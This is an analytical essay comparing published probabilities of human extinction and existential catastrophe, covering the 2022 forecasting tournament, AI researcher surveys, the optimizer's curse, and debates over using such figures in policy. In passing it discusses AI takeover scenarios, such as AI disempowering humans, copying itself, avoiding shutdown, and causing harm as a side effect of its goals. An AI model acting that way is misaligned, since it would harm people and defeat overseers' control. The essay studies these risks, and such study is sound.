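| Leslie | 1996 | Human extinction | Five centuries | 30% | – |
| Rees | 2003 | Civilisation does not survive | To 2100 | 50% or more | – |
| Oxford survey | 2008 | Human extinction | To 2100 | 19% | 5% |
| MacAskill | 2019–20 | Existential catastrophe | This century | 1% | – |
| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe | To 2120 | 17% | 10% |
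| Tournament, experts | 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | To 2100 | 6% | 3% |
| Tournament, superforecasters | 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | To 2100 | 1% | 0.38% |
| AI study, worried group | 2023 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | To 2100 | – | 20% |
| AI study, sceptics | 2023 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | To 2100 | – | 0.12% |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 100 years | – | 5% |
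| Metaculus | 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction | To 2100 | 5% | about 3% |

### Which figures are comparable

The 2008 survey, the tournament and the Metaculus question cover nearly the same event and end in the same year, so their totals of 19%, 6%, 1% and 5% are the easiest to compare. Ord's and MacAskill's estimates are also comparable, because both cover existential catastrophe over about a century. Ord's is 17 times MacAskill's, although the two had worked together for years and knew each other's arguments. MacAskill had argued that people should start out sceptical of any claim that they live at an unusually important time, which probably explains much of the gap.

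Leslie's estimate of 30% over five centuries is equivalent to about 7% per century if the risk is the same in every century. Rees's figure is about civilisation, which could collapse without humans going extinct, so it is more comparable to the tournament's forecasts of a global catastrophe than to any forecast of extinction.

*The Extinction Tournament* (2023), by the blogger Scott Alexander, compares Ord's total directly with the tournament's forecasts of extinction, which is misleading because Ord's definition is broader. The difference matters most for AI, since his 10% includes takeovers that leave people alive. A commenter on the 2023 study estimated that extinction from AI was perhaps a fifth as likely as an extremely bad outcome. Applied to Ord's 10%, that ratio gives an extinction risk of 2%, which is below the tournament experts' 3% but about five times the superforecasters' 0.38%.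 The broader definition could therefore explain all of the gap between Ord and the AI experts, but only part of the gap between Ord and the superforecasters.

The estimates are also not independent. Ord, MacAskill, Sandberg and Bostrom all worked in Oxford, mostly in the same small institutes. The tournament's question on nuclear catastrophe came with a list of earlier estimates that included Ord's and the 2008 survey's. Agreement between these sources is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be.

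Growiec and Prettner pass on a warning that Metaculus users can safely predict survival, because nobody will care about lost points if everyone is dead. Even so, Metaculus users have been more pessimistic than the superforecasters. In Alexander's comparison, Metaculus users put the chance that a catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 30% in the summer of 2022, against the superforecasters' 9%. By July 2023, the Metaculus estimate had risen to 38%. Alexander suspects that the site attracts people who already worry about existential risk.

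### How the tournament worked

The tournament (XPT) had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*. Rose Hadshar, who summarised the AI forecasts with the institute, reverses the numbers, but that can't be right because 88 superforecasters answered the main questions.

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) describes the four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their answers after discussion. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team. Finally, everyone saw other teams' forecasts and arguments and could revise once more.

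The organisers promised prizes for accurate answers to questions that would resolve in 2024 and 2030. They couldn't do this for questions about 2050 or 2100, so they used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also predict each other's answers and earn a higher score for predicting them correctly. They also gave prizes for good written arguments.

Alexander notes that the Black Death and the Mongol conquests may each have killed about a fifth of the world's population, but over decades. It's therefore unclear whether either would have met the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe, which was the death of a tenth of humanity within five years. The tournament defined extinction as a population below 5,000, which is a very demanding standard. One team pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara and that perhaps ten thousand belong to uncontacted tribes.

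### What the participants forecast

These are the median forecasts for 2100:

| Cause | Catastrophe, experts | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Extinction, experts | Extinction, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 20% | 9% | 6% | 1% |
| AI | 12% | 2.13% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 8% | 4% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | – | 0.8% | – | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | – | 1% | – | 0.0018% |
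| Other natural hazards | – | 0.05% | – | 0.0043% |

The experts in the AI row are about 30 AI specialists, and those in the nuclear row are only 13 specialists in nuclear weapons. Hadshar gives only the superforecasters' figures for the last three rows.

The experts' forecast of extinction is about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear weapons. The disagreement about AI was mostly about whether it would kill people on a huge scale at all. The experts thought an AI catastrophe was 5.6 times as likely as the superforecasters did, but the ratio of extinction to catastrophe was similar in both groups, at 25% and 18%. On nuclear weapons, the groups disagreed mostly about whether a catastrophe would lead to extinction. The experts thought a nuclear catastrophe was only twice as likely as the superforecasters did, but their ratio of extinction to catastrophe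 was about 7%, compared with 2% for the superforecasters. These are ratios of medians, so they only roughly describe what any one person believed.

The forecasters' written arguments fit this reading. The Forecasting Research Institute found that much of the disagreement came from doubts about nuclear winter. Some forecasters expected a catastrophic one after a war between India and Pakistan, while others doubted that even a global war would cause one. Teams also argued about whether to start from a rate of zero, since nobody has killed a tenth of humanity with nuclear weapons, or from one or two hostile uses in 77 years, counting Hiroshima and Nagasaki. One team reported that this choice changed the estimates by a factor of ten or more.

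Forecasters with low estimates of the risk from AI stressed how hard it would be to find and kill people in remote places, and how little an AI system would gain by it. Their opponents answered that a more advanced system could invent weapons nobody has thought of, or destroy something people need to live, such as oxygen in the air, as a side effect of pursuing another goal.

Estimates of biological risk are harder to compare. The organisers' funders worried that discussing the worst engineered pandemics could spread dangerous ideas, so the organisers asked about them only in a survey after the tournament. During the tournament, they asked about a pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity. Clancy reports that the experts put the chance of an engineered pathogen doing this by 2100 at 10.25%, and the superforecasters put it at 4%. The two groups differed much more on extinction. He calculates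 that the experts' forecasts imply a yearly risk of extinction from new biological dangers 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do.

Ord also differs most from the superforecasters on engineered pandemics. His estimate of 1 in 30 is more than 300 times their 0.01%, and his broader definition can't plausibly explain so large a gap. They nearly agree on nuclear war, at 0.1% and 0.074%, although his figure includes collapse and theirs doesn't. The nuclear experts' 0.55% is more surprising because it is over five times Ord's estimate, even though the event they were estimating is harder to bring about.

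The superforecasters' rows for extinction add up to about 0.47%, about half of their total of 1%. The organisers asked for the total separately, and medians don't have to add up. But the forecasters may also have allowed for dangers they weren't asked about, as Ord does with the "unforeseen" row in his table.

The superforecasters took AI risk seriously despite their low estimates. Hadshar reports that both groups would have given AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 and of 100 new researchers. The organisers also asked how to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks. In their answers after the tournament, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second. They seem to have thought that AI was underfunded at existing levels of spending, which Ord's rule of dividing a budget in proportion to risk doesn't take into account.

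### Why so few people changed their minds

After four months of discussion, neither group had persuaded the other much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed, and doing so more freely on distant questions because nobody would ever show them to be wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how worried other participants were.

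Some participants blamed the format. One recalled losing motivation because his team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and because feedback took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten the question. Another wanted to set up calls to discuss disagreements. The superforecaster Peter McCluskey, whom Alexander quotes, didn't notice anyone on his teams with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also thought that having 59 questions left too little persuasion on each.

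The experts were an unusual sample as well. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. People willing to spend months debating existential risk may be more open to strange possibilities than their colleagues, so the experts' medians may not represent their fields.

Participants who did best at reciprocal scoring gave lower estimates. Among the top fifth, the median forecast of extinction from AI was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts, though the latter group had only five people. This would support the sceptics if people who are good at predicting others' opinions are also good at predicting events, but nobody has established that over such long periods. The superforecasters' advantage at reciprocal scoring came entirely from predicting the answers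 of other superforecasters, a small community whose members had often discussed forecasts with each other.

The format of the question may also have affected the forecasts. In a parallel survey of the public, the tournament's organisers found that asking for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, produced estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than asking for percentages. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute thought that the tournament's participants were less susceptible, because superforecasters are used to probabilities and most experts already had a view. That's plausible, but even an effect a thousand times weaker would matter for forecasts this small. According to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, 3% to 6% of the extinction forecasts were exactly zero, depending on the question, and most of these came from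 superforecasters.

Alexander had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. After reading the results, he lowered his estimate to 20–25%. He joked that he didn't lower it further because he was following the example of the participants, who hadn't updated on each other's views either.

### What the sceptics and the worried disagree about

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran another study, this time with 22 people and only about AI. Eleven were sceptical of existential risk from AI, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were experts worried about it, whom Open Philanthropy staff and other effective altruists had recommended. Open Philanthropy paid for the study. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

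The organisers defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. The sceptics' estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six members who lowered their estimates attributed this to the attention politicians and the public began paying to AI after GPT-4's release, not to anything the sceptics had told them.

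Each side in the study could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main cause of their disagreement. Both sides also expected powerful AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median worried participant gave 88%.

The worried group and the sceptics disagreed far more about what would happen afterwards. The worried group's median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the precedent that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to less intelligent ones, as the arrival of humans was for large mammals on most continents.

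The two groups' estimates are much closer over the next thousand years. The worried group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad, and the sceptics gave 30%. This is partly because the question covers a broader set of outcomes. Still, many sceptics found their own estimates worryingly high, and one wrote that "a 1% risk is a high risk".

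The organisers also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Such cruxes mattered to the sceptics because real demonstrations would change their minds, which theory hadn't done. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 demonstrated harmful behaviour, but it doesn't show that a system can survive and spread against its makers' wishes.

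### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By mid-2025 the institute could check 38 of the tournament's forecasts, which it did in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, shows that both groups badly underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they had given to what actually happened on four tests:

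| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better on every row. The same advances in language models lie behind all four results, so the evidence is closer to a single surprise that the experts thought two to four times as likely as the superforecasters did. Multiplying the ratios would make the four results about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters', but that calculation would be valid only if the results were independent.

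Outside AI, the experts had no such advantage. Both groups were too hopeful about climate technology. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the groups' accuracy was almost the same, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the existing trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which is a reason to prefer the tournament's medians to any one person's guess.

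The results undermine the superforecasters' expectations about the speed of AI progress, but their low estimate of extinction depends only partly on those expectations. After the tournament, the organisers asked people to estimate the risk of extinction by 2100 if AI that could cheaply replace human labour had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median estimate rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate therefore went from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times.

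The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions and their beliefs about any of the long-run risks. This doesn't show that skill is irrelevant to forecasts about 2100, because all the questions resolved within about three years, and predicting a benchmark score takes different knowledge from judging whether an advanced AI system would kill people.

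More of the forecasts can be scored in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put the chance of that at 1% and the experts at 9%. The extinction forecasts will remain nearly impossible to score. The experts gave a 97% chance that AI won't have killed everyone by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 99.6%, so that outcome would barely favour one forecast over the other.

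### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys reach many more AI specialists than the 30 in the tournament, but require much less thought from each. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Some respondents answered a narrower question, about the chance of this happening because humans could not control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the wording alone changed the median by at least a factor of two.

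The survey's 5% includes futures in which people survive but are disempowered, so it is more comparable to Ord's 10% for unaligned AI than to the tournament experts' 3%. By that comparison, the median AI researcher thinks the risk is about half as high as Ord does.

The medians also don't show how much specialists disagree. Growiec and Prettner summarise a 2025 survey of AI experts that found two camps. One sees AI as a controllable tool and gives low estimates, while the other sees it as an agent that people may not be able to control and gives high ones. Part of the disagreement came from how much the experts knew about the main arguments in AI safety. Public estimates vary even more, from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun to about 50% for Geoffrey Hinton and over 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky. They are usually given without a time period or a precise definition.

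Even identical figures can rest on quite different beliefs. Growiec and Prettner calculate the probability of doom as

p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

where p₁ is the chance that AI able to do all economically valuable work better than people arrives in the period, p₂ is the chance that it then takes over the important decisions, p₃ is the chance that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start, and p₄ is the chance that its goals begin well but can't be corrected later. Someone who gives every step 50% gets 19%. Someone who is certain that such AI will arrive, but gives the other steps 30%, 30% and 50%, gets almost the same total. If the AI did arrive, the first person's estimate would double to about 38%, and the second person's wouldn't change.

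## How far the estimates can be wrong

When forecasters disagree by a factor of a hundred, at least some of them are wrong, but the spread of their answers doesn't show how wrong any one of them is, or in which direction. Different kinds of error make very low estimates too low and the highest estimates too high.

### When the argument itself is wrong

Suppose that a scientific report puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the reasoning behind it is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the possibility that it isn't. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. The catastrophe can happen with a sound argument or with a flawed one, and the two probabilities add up:

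P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The report supplies only P(X | A). As an example, Ord and colleagues assume that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that the catastrophe would then have a one in a thousand chance of happening:

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

That is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the scientists refined their calculation and got one in a trillion, the answer would still be about one in a million. A separate argument for the same conclusion would help much more. If it also had a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws were independent, both arguments would fail only one time in a million. With the other values unchanged, the risk would drop to about two in a billion. In practice, two arguments often share a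 theory or data, and then the second one adds less.

One in a thousand is, if anything, too low an estimate of how often scientific papers are flawed. Journals retract about 1 in 16,000 biomedical papers, but a study that Ord and colleagues cite estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers also escape retraction. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results had mistakes, though most were rounding or copying errors and few would overturn a conclusion.

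Ord and colleagues suggest judging the theory, the model and the calculations separately:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculations correct)

NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric, although nothing was wrong with the physics. If the theory has a 99.9% chance of being correct, the model 99% and the calculations 99.9% (invented values), the argument has a 1.2% chance of being flawed, which raises the risk in the example to about 12 in a million.

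Ord's table has one entry as small as the report's, his one-in-a-billion estimate for exploding stars. Anyone who found a mistake in the astronomy might fall back on something like 1 in 10,000, his figure for all natural hazards together. The estimate would stay near one in a billion only if the chance of such a mistake were below 1 in 100,000, and the 2008 paper recommends far less confidence than that. But even a hundredfold increase in the exploding-star estimate would not visibly change his total.

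The formula moves every estimate towards what a person would believe without the argument. An estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall, but Ord's 10% for AI could move either way. Someone who gives Ord's reasoning a 50% chance of being sound ends up at 5.5% if they would otherwise put the risk at 1%, and at 15% if they would otherwise put it at 20%.

### Why the top of a ranking tends to be too high

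The optimizer's curse is the tendency for the top item in a ranking of noisy estimates to be overestimated. Suppose threat A has a true risk of 0.25% and threat B a true risk of 1%. If a researcher estimates them at 2% and 1.1%, A ranks first because the researcher overestimated it eightfold. Even when the largest risk does rank first, an overestimate has often helped put it there.

The blogger titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, built a simple model of how large this effect could be for existential risks. It has four steps:

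1. Draw the true risks of 100 threats from a power law with a minimum of 1 in 10 million, so that threats ten times as dangerous are ten times as rare.
2. Multiply each true risk by a random error. The errors have a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, so about 68% of the estimates are within a factor of 100 of the truth, in either direction.
3. Cut any estimate above 100% down to 100%, then pick the threat with the highest estimate.
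4. Repeat several thousand times.

In one run, the top threat appeared to have a 6.64% chance of ending humanity, when its true risk was 0.00002%. Across all runs, the top threat's risk was overestimated by a median factor of more than 50,000.

This is easy to check by hand. If every threat were equally dangerous, the ranking would depend only on the errors, and the winner would be the threat with the largest one. The largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution is about 1.54 on average when N is 10, and 2.51 when N is 100. With errors of σ = 2 orders of magnitude, a typical overestimate is

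10^(2 × 1.54) ≈ 1,200 for 10 threats

10^(2 × 2.51) ≈ 100,000 for 100 threats

The simulation gives about 1,000 for 10 threats. For 100 threats, it gives about half the figure calculated by hand, because the threats differ a little and some of the top-ranked threat's lead is real.

The more the true risks differ, the weaker the curse becomes. Suppose their logarithms follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of τ orders of magnitude, which is easier to work with than a power law. The exponent is then σ²/√(σ² + τ²) times the same 1.54 or 2.51:

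| Typical error (σ) | True spread (τ) | Overestimate, 10 threats | Overestimate, 100 threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.43 | 1,000 | 80,000 |
| 2 | 2 | 150 | 3,500 |
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 60 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |

The top row has the same spread of true risks as titotal's power law. The bottom row roughly matches Ord's claim that his estimates could be wrong by a factor of 3. If he is right, the curse hardly matters. The dispute is therefore mostly about how large the errors are compared with the real differences between threats.

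### How large the errors are

titotal chose two orders of magnitude after looking at how widely experts' answers vary in surveys. titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* (2026), mentions one in which AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

Data don't always make the estimates more reliable. The same post uses a record of over 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which attacks become rarer in a regular pattern as the death toll rises, and extends the trend to an attack that kills everyone, which gives a 3 in a billion chance over 50 years. Millett and Snyder-Beattie used the same kind of extrapolation for biological and chemical terrorism alone, and their figure comes to about 1 in 14,000 over the same period, more than 20,000 times as high. The pattern in titotal's data covers three orders of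 magnitude in the death toll, and the extrapolation extends it by another seven.

People also tend to treat ignorance as a reason to choose a middling number. titotal imagines a friend who knows nothing about volcanoes and, wanting to be humble, gives Yellowstone a 5% chance of a supereruption in the next 50 years. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his is about 700 times too high. Estimates can also be too low. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages, which ignored that getting through one stage would make the next easier.

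The spread of answers is still only a rough guide to how wrong the estimates are. Careless answers at the extremes widen the spread, and a mistake that everyone makes doesn't show up in it.

### Whether the model fits the real list of threats

In the most popular reply to titotal's post, dan.pandori argued that the choice of parameters fully explains the result. The true risks in the model mostly lie within a factor of 100 of one another, while the estimates span about eight orders of magnitude. When titotal reran the model with a wider range of true risks and errors of 1.5 orders of magnitude, the estimate for the top threat was still more than 100 times too high, though this overestimate is several hundred times smaller than the headline figure.

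titotal considers the power law the likeliest weak point. Earthquakes, floods and deaths in war roughly follow power laws, at least over part of their range, but those patterns compare small and large events of one kind. It is a leap to assume that the risks from asteroids, viruses and AI are related in the same way.

The power law also makes serious threats almost impossible. With a minimum of 1 in 10 million, the chance that a given threat has a true risk of 1% or more is 1 in 100,000, so the chance that any of the 100 does is about 1 in 1,000. Another commenter, Jack_S, made this objection without the arithmetic. titotal picked the minimum so that the top estimates would look realistic, and says that this choice doesn't affect the size of the overestimate. That is true only while the risks are tiny. A threat with a true risk of 1% can't be overestimated by more than a factor of 100, because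 no probability exceeds 100%. Anyone who uses the model to conclude that AI risk is negligible has already assumed most of that conclusion.

Even under the model's assumptions, 50,000 is too large a correction. For a threat with an estimate of 6.64%, Bayes' rule gives a median true risk of about 1 in 2.4 million but an average of about 1 in 38,000, because the threat has a small chance of being one of the really dangerous ones. A credence should match the average, so the right correction for that threat is a factor of about 2,500, compared with about 160,000 for the median.

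The number of threats also matters, and Ord's table has eleven rows, not a hundred. titotal replies that a threat counts if somebody dismissed it after a rough calculation that could have gone the other way. This seems right for something like self-replicating nanotechnology, but it's hard to believe that ninety threats came that close to being included in Ord's list.

The model also assumes that the errors are independent. If a researcher is too pessimistic about everything, all the estimates rise together and the ranking stays the same, so only errors specific to one threat can move it to the top of the ranking. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the part specific to each threat has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude instead of two, which cuts the hand-calculated figure for 100 threats from 100,000 to about 320. That figure excludes the error from shared pessimism. titotal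 thinks including correlations would probably weaken the curse.

The model also doesn't allow for people checking the estimate for the top-ranked threat. A new estimate by someone who had never heard of the first one would not suffer from the curse, because nobody would have selected it for being high. Such people are hard to find for AI. titotal thinks an early overestimate by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about AI, could have spread through the groups that later produced most of the rankings. Jack_S answers that several people identified the danger independently, often before anyone had ranked the threats, and that researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio came from quite different intellectual backgrounds.

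Some evidence supports Jack_S here. The superforecasters in the tournament mostly came from outside effective altruism and gave much lower figures, but they too thought AI was more likely to cause extinction than any other named cause. This makes it less likely that AI leads the list only because of one community's mistake, but it does little to support a figure as high as 10%.

For a list of about ten threats with large real differences between them, the table above suggests dividing an estimate by between 5 and 150. This would reduce Ord's 10% for AI to between 2% and 0.07%. The superforecasters' 0.38% is within this range, though it covers only extinction. But this correction ignores everything people know about AI in particular. titotal notes that the charity evaluator GiveWell divides its estimate for deworming by about 8 because the estimate depends heavily on a single trial. titotal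 found no existential risk estimate with a similar adjustment. GiveWell knows roughly what a normal result looks like because it can compare deworming with many other health programmes, but nobody has a comparable set of existential threats.

### What happens to the ranking

*Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* suggests reading Ord's table as a ranking. Although the curse spoils the numbers, the ranking is still useful when all the estimates are equally uncertain. As a commenter called MaxReith noted, the best choice in that case is still the threat with the highest estimate, even though it's probably not as dangerous as it looks.

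Estimates can rank risks in the wrong order when some are much more uncertain than others. In one simulation, titotal compared 50 "grounded" threats, whose estimates had errors of one order of magnitude, with 50 "speculative" threats, whose estimates had errors of two. The true risks came from the same distribution. In the median case, the speculative threat with the highest estimate looked 175 times as dangerous as the grounded threat with the highest estimate, but the grounded threat was actually 4 times as dangerous as the speculative one. Ord rates AI as 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war. If he also thought his AI estimate was much more uncertain, he could consistently conclude that nuclear war was the greater risk.

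His rule of dividing money in proportion to risk is sensitive to this, because it would send over half the budget to the row with the least data. Several commenters took the curse as a reason to spread money more evenly, but simon pointed out that this doesn't necessarily follow. If each extra dollar did as much good as the last, it would still be best to fund only the option that looks best. Spreading money makes sense if the first few million spent on a problem achieve more than the next few, which is usually true. Jack_S added that great uncertainty is also a reason to pay for research, since a better estimate could change where a lot of money goes.

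### How people produce the numbers

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, of existential hazards, reviewed 67 published estimates and rated ten methods. These are some of their ratings, with examples of each kind of method that include later work:

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
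| Individual opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Ord's table |
| Simple models and extrapolation | Low | Low | High | Millett and Snyder-Beattie's power laws |
| Surveys of experts | Medium | Low | Medium | The 2023 survey of AI researchers |
| Structured group judgement | Medium to high | Medium | Low | The 2022 tournament |
| Adapted scientific models | High | High | Very low | Asteroid impact models |

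No method did well on everything, and the ones that are quick to apply tended to be the worst. About 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument.

Estimates can also disagree when they come from the same model. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk of a pandemic from gain-of-function research on influenza, which gives the virus new abilities in order to study them. Both came from the same simple model, but they differed by more than seven orders of magnitude, so at least one must be wrong by a factor of 3,000 or more. Beard and colleagues also criticise Hellman for openly choosing evidence about nuclear war that wouldn't make him look alarmist.

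Some estimates use almost no evidence about particular dangers. The "doomsday argument" is that people alive today are probably not among the very first humans who will ever live, so humanity is less likely to have an enormous future. Different versions give very different results, including a 20% chance that humanity won't survive the next century. Beard and colleagues give the approach their lowest rating on everything except ease of use, although they think it could help people choose a starting point before they look at the evidence.

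Tonn and Stiefel (2013), in *Evaluating methods for estimating existential risks*, had already complained that no estimate of extinction risk rested on a rigorous method. Beard and colleagues thought the field could improve with little effort. Most people need only a few hours of training to judge how uncertain they are, yet few of those publishing estimates had done any. Many also failed to state their uncertainty or explain their reasoning, mainly, Beard and colleagues thought, because they feared looking less credible or being proved wrong. Researchers also kept citing weak figures when better ones existed. Seth Baum, who replied to the review in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, stressed that rigorous methods are harder to use. Beard and colleagues, in *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), agreed but insisted that the field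 could easily improve on both rigour and ease of use.

They mainly recommended structured group methods, such as the Delphi technique, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of one another's reasons and answer again. They described how David Manheim questioned specialists in infectious disease, who at first denied that a natural disease could kill a billion people. He asked them for a fundamental reason why it was impossible, and what such a disease would have to be like. All but one then gave useful answers, which agreed reasonably well. A sceptic might object that his questioning had persuaded them to change their minds.

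Participants in the 2022 tournament followed much of this advice and still did not agree about the risk of extinction. Forecasters can use better procedures to remove careless mistakes and still lack the evidence they need.

### Whether governments should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base decisions on forecasts of extinction from AI. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases or a reliable theory. Forecasters have both for asteroid impacts, since astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and physicists can calculate the effects of large ones. For AI, forecasters have no reliable theory, and they can learn very little from the extinction of other species or the industrial revolution about whether people will lose control of a superintelligent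 system, so they have to rely on their own judgement.

Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can build a track record on such rare events that would justify trusting that judgement. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, and the other never reports less than 1%. If the probabilities were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster scored higher. They conclude that a habit of overestimating rare events is impossible to detect.

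This claim goes too far because the two people in their example forecast different events, so luck outweighs the difference between them. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough, or only about 1,000 if every question were about an event with a true probability below 1%. But the number needed rises as the probabilities fall. Detecting a forecaster who never gives a probability below 1 in 10,000 would take over 100,000 questions about events rarer than that. Skill at predicting rare accidents or election upsets also might not carry over to AI.

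Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the forecasts to be too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Common scoring rules penalize forecasters severely if an event they called nearly impossible happens, but hardly at all for exaggerating a tiny risk. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside reasons why forecasts might be too low, arguing that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict people's freedom. That political principle is not evidence about the size of the risk. A reader commented that uncertainty means the forecasts could be too low as well as too high, and that it is hard to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk.

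Narayanan and Kapoor would trust superforecasters over AI experts if they had to choose, because specialists have often done worse at forecasting. The tournament's results so far offer little support for that preference, since its experts did better than its superforecasters on the AI questions.

A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus answered them in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. People who avoid numbers still make claims about the future, and words like "negligible" are as vague as the phrases Ord complained about. The reply also cites Metaculus users' forecasts of a Russian invasion of Ukraine. They put the chance at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at 70% by 11 February 2022, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying that Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. But states have invaded their neighbours many times, so this success doesn't show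 that people can forecast something without precedent.

One of the reply's own examples unintentionally makes a better case for numbers. In it, someone puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million, but would raise that to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. This person gives such an attack a 1% chance. These beliefs are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one in a thousand risk is already 1 in 100,000, ten times the person's original estimate. The inconsistency would have been easy to miss if the person had said "extremely unlikely" and "quite unlikely".

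Governments can't avoid an implicit estimate either. Suppose a safeguard costs $80 billion and would remove 1% of the risk from AI, and value the lives of the 8 billion people now alive at $1 million each (all invented figures). The safeguard is worth its price if

risk × 0.01 × $8,000 trillion > $80 billion

which means a risk above 1 in 1,000. A government that weighs costs and benefits in this way and turns the safeguard down is acting as if the risk were lower than that, even if no official ever writes a number down.

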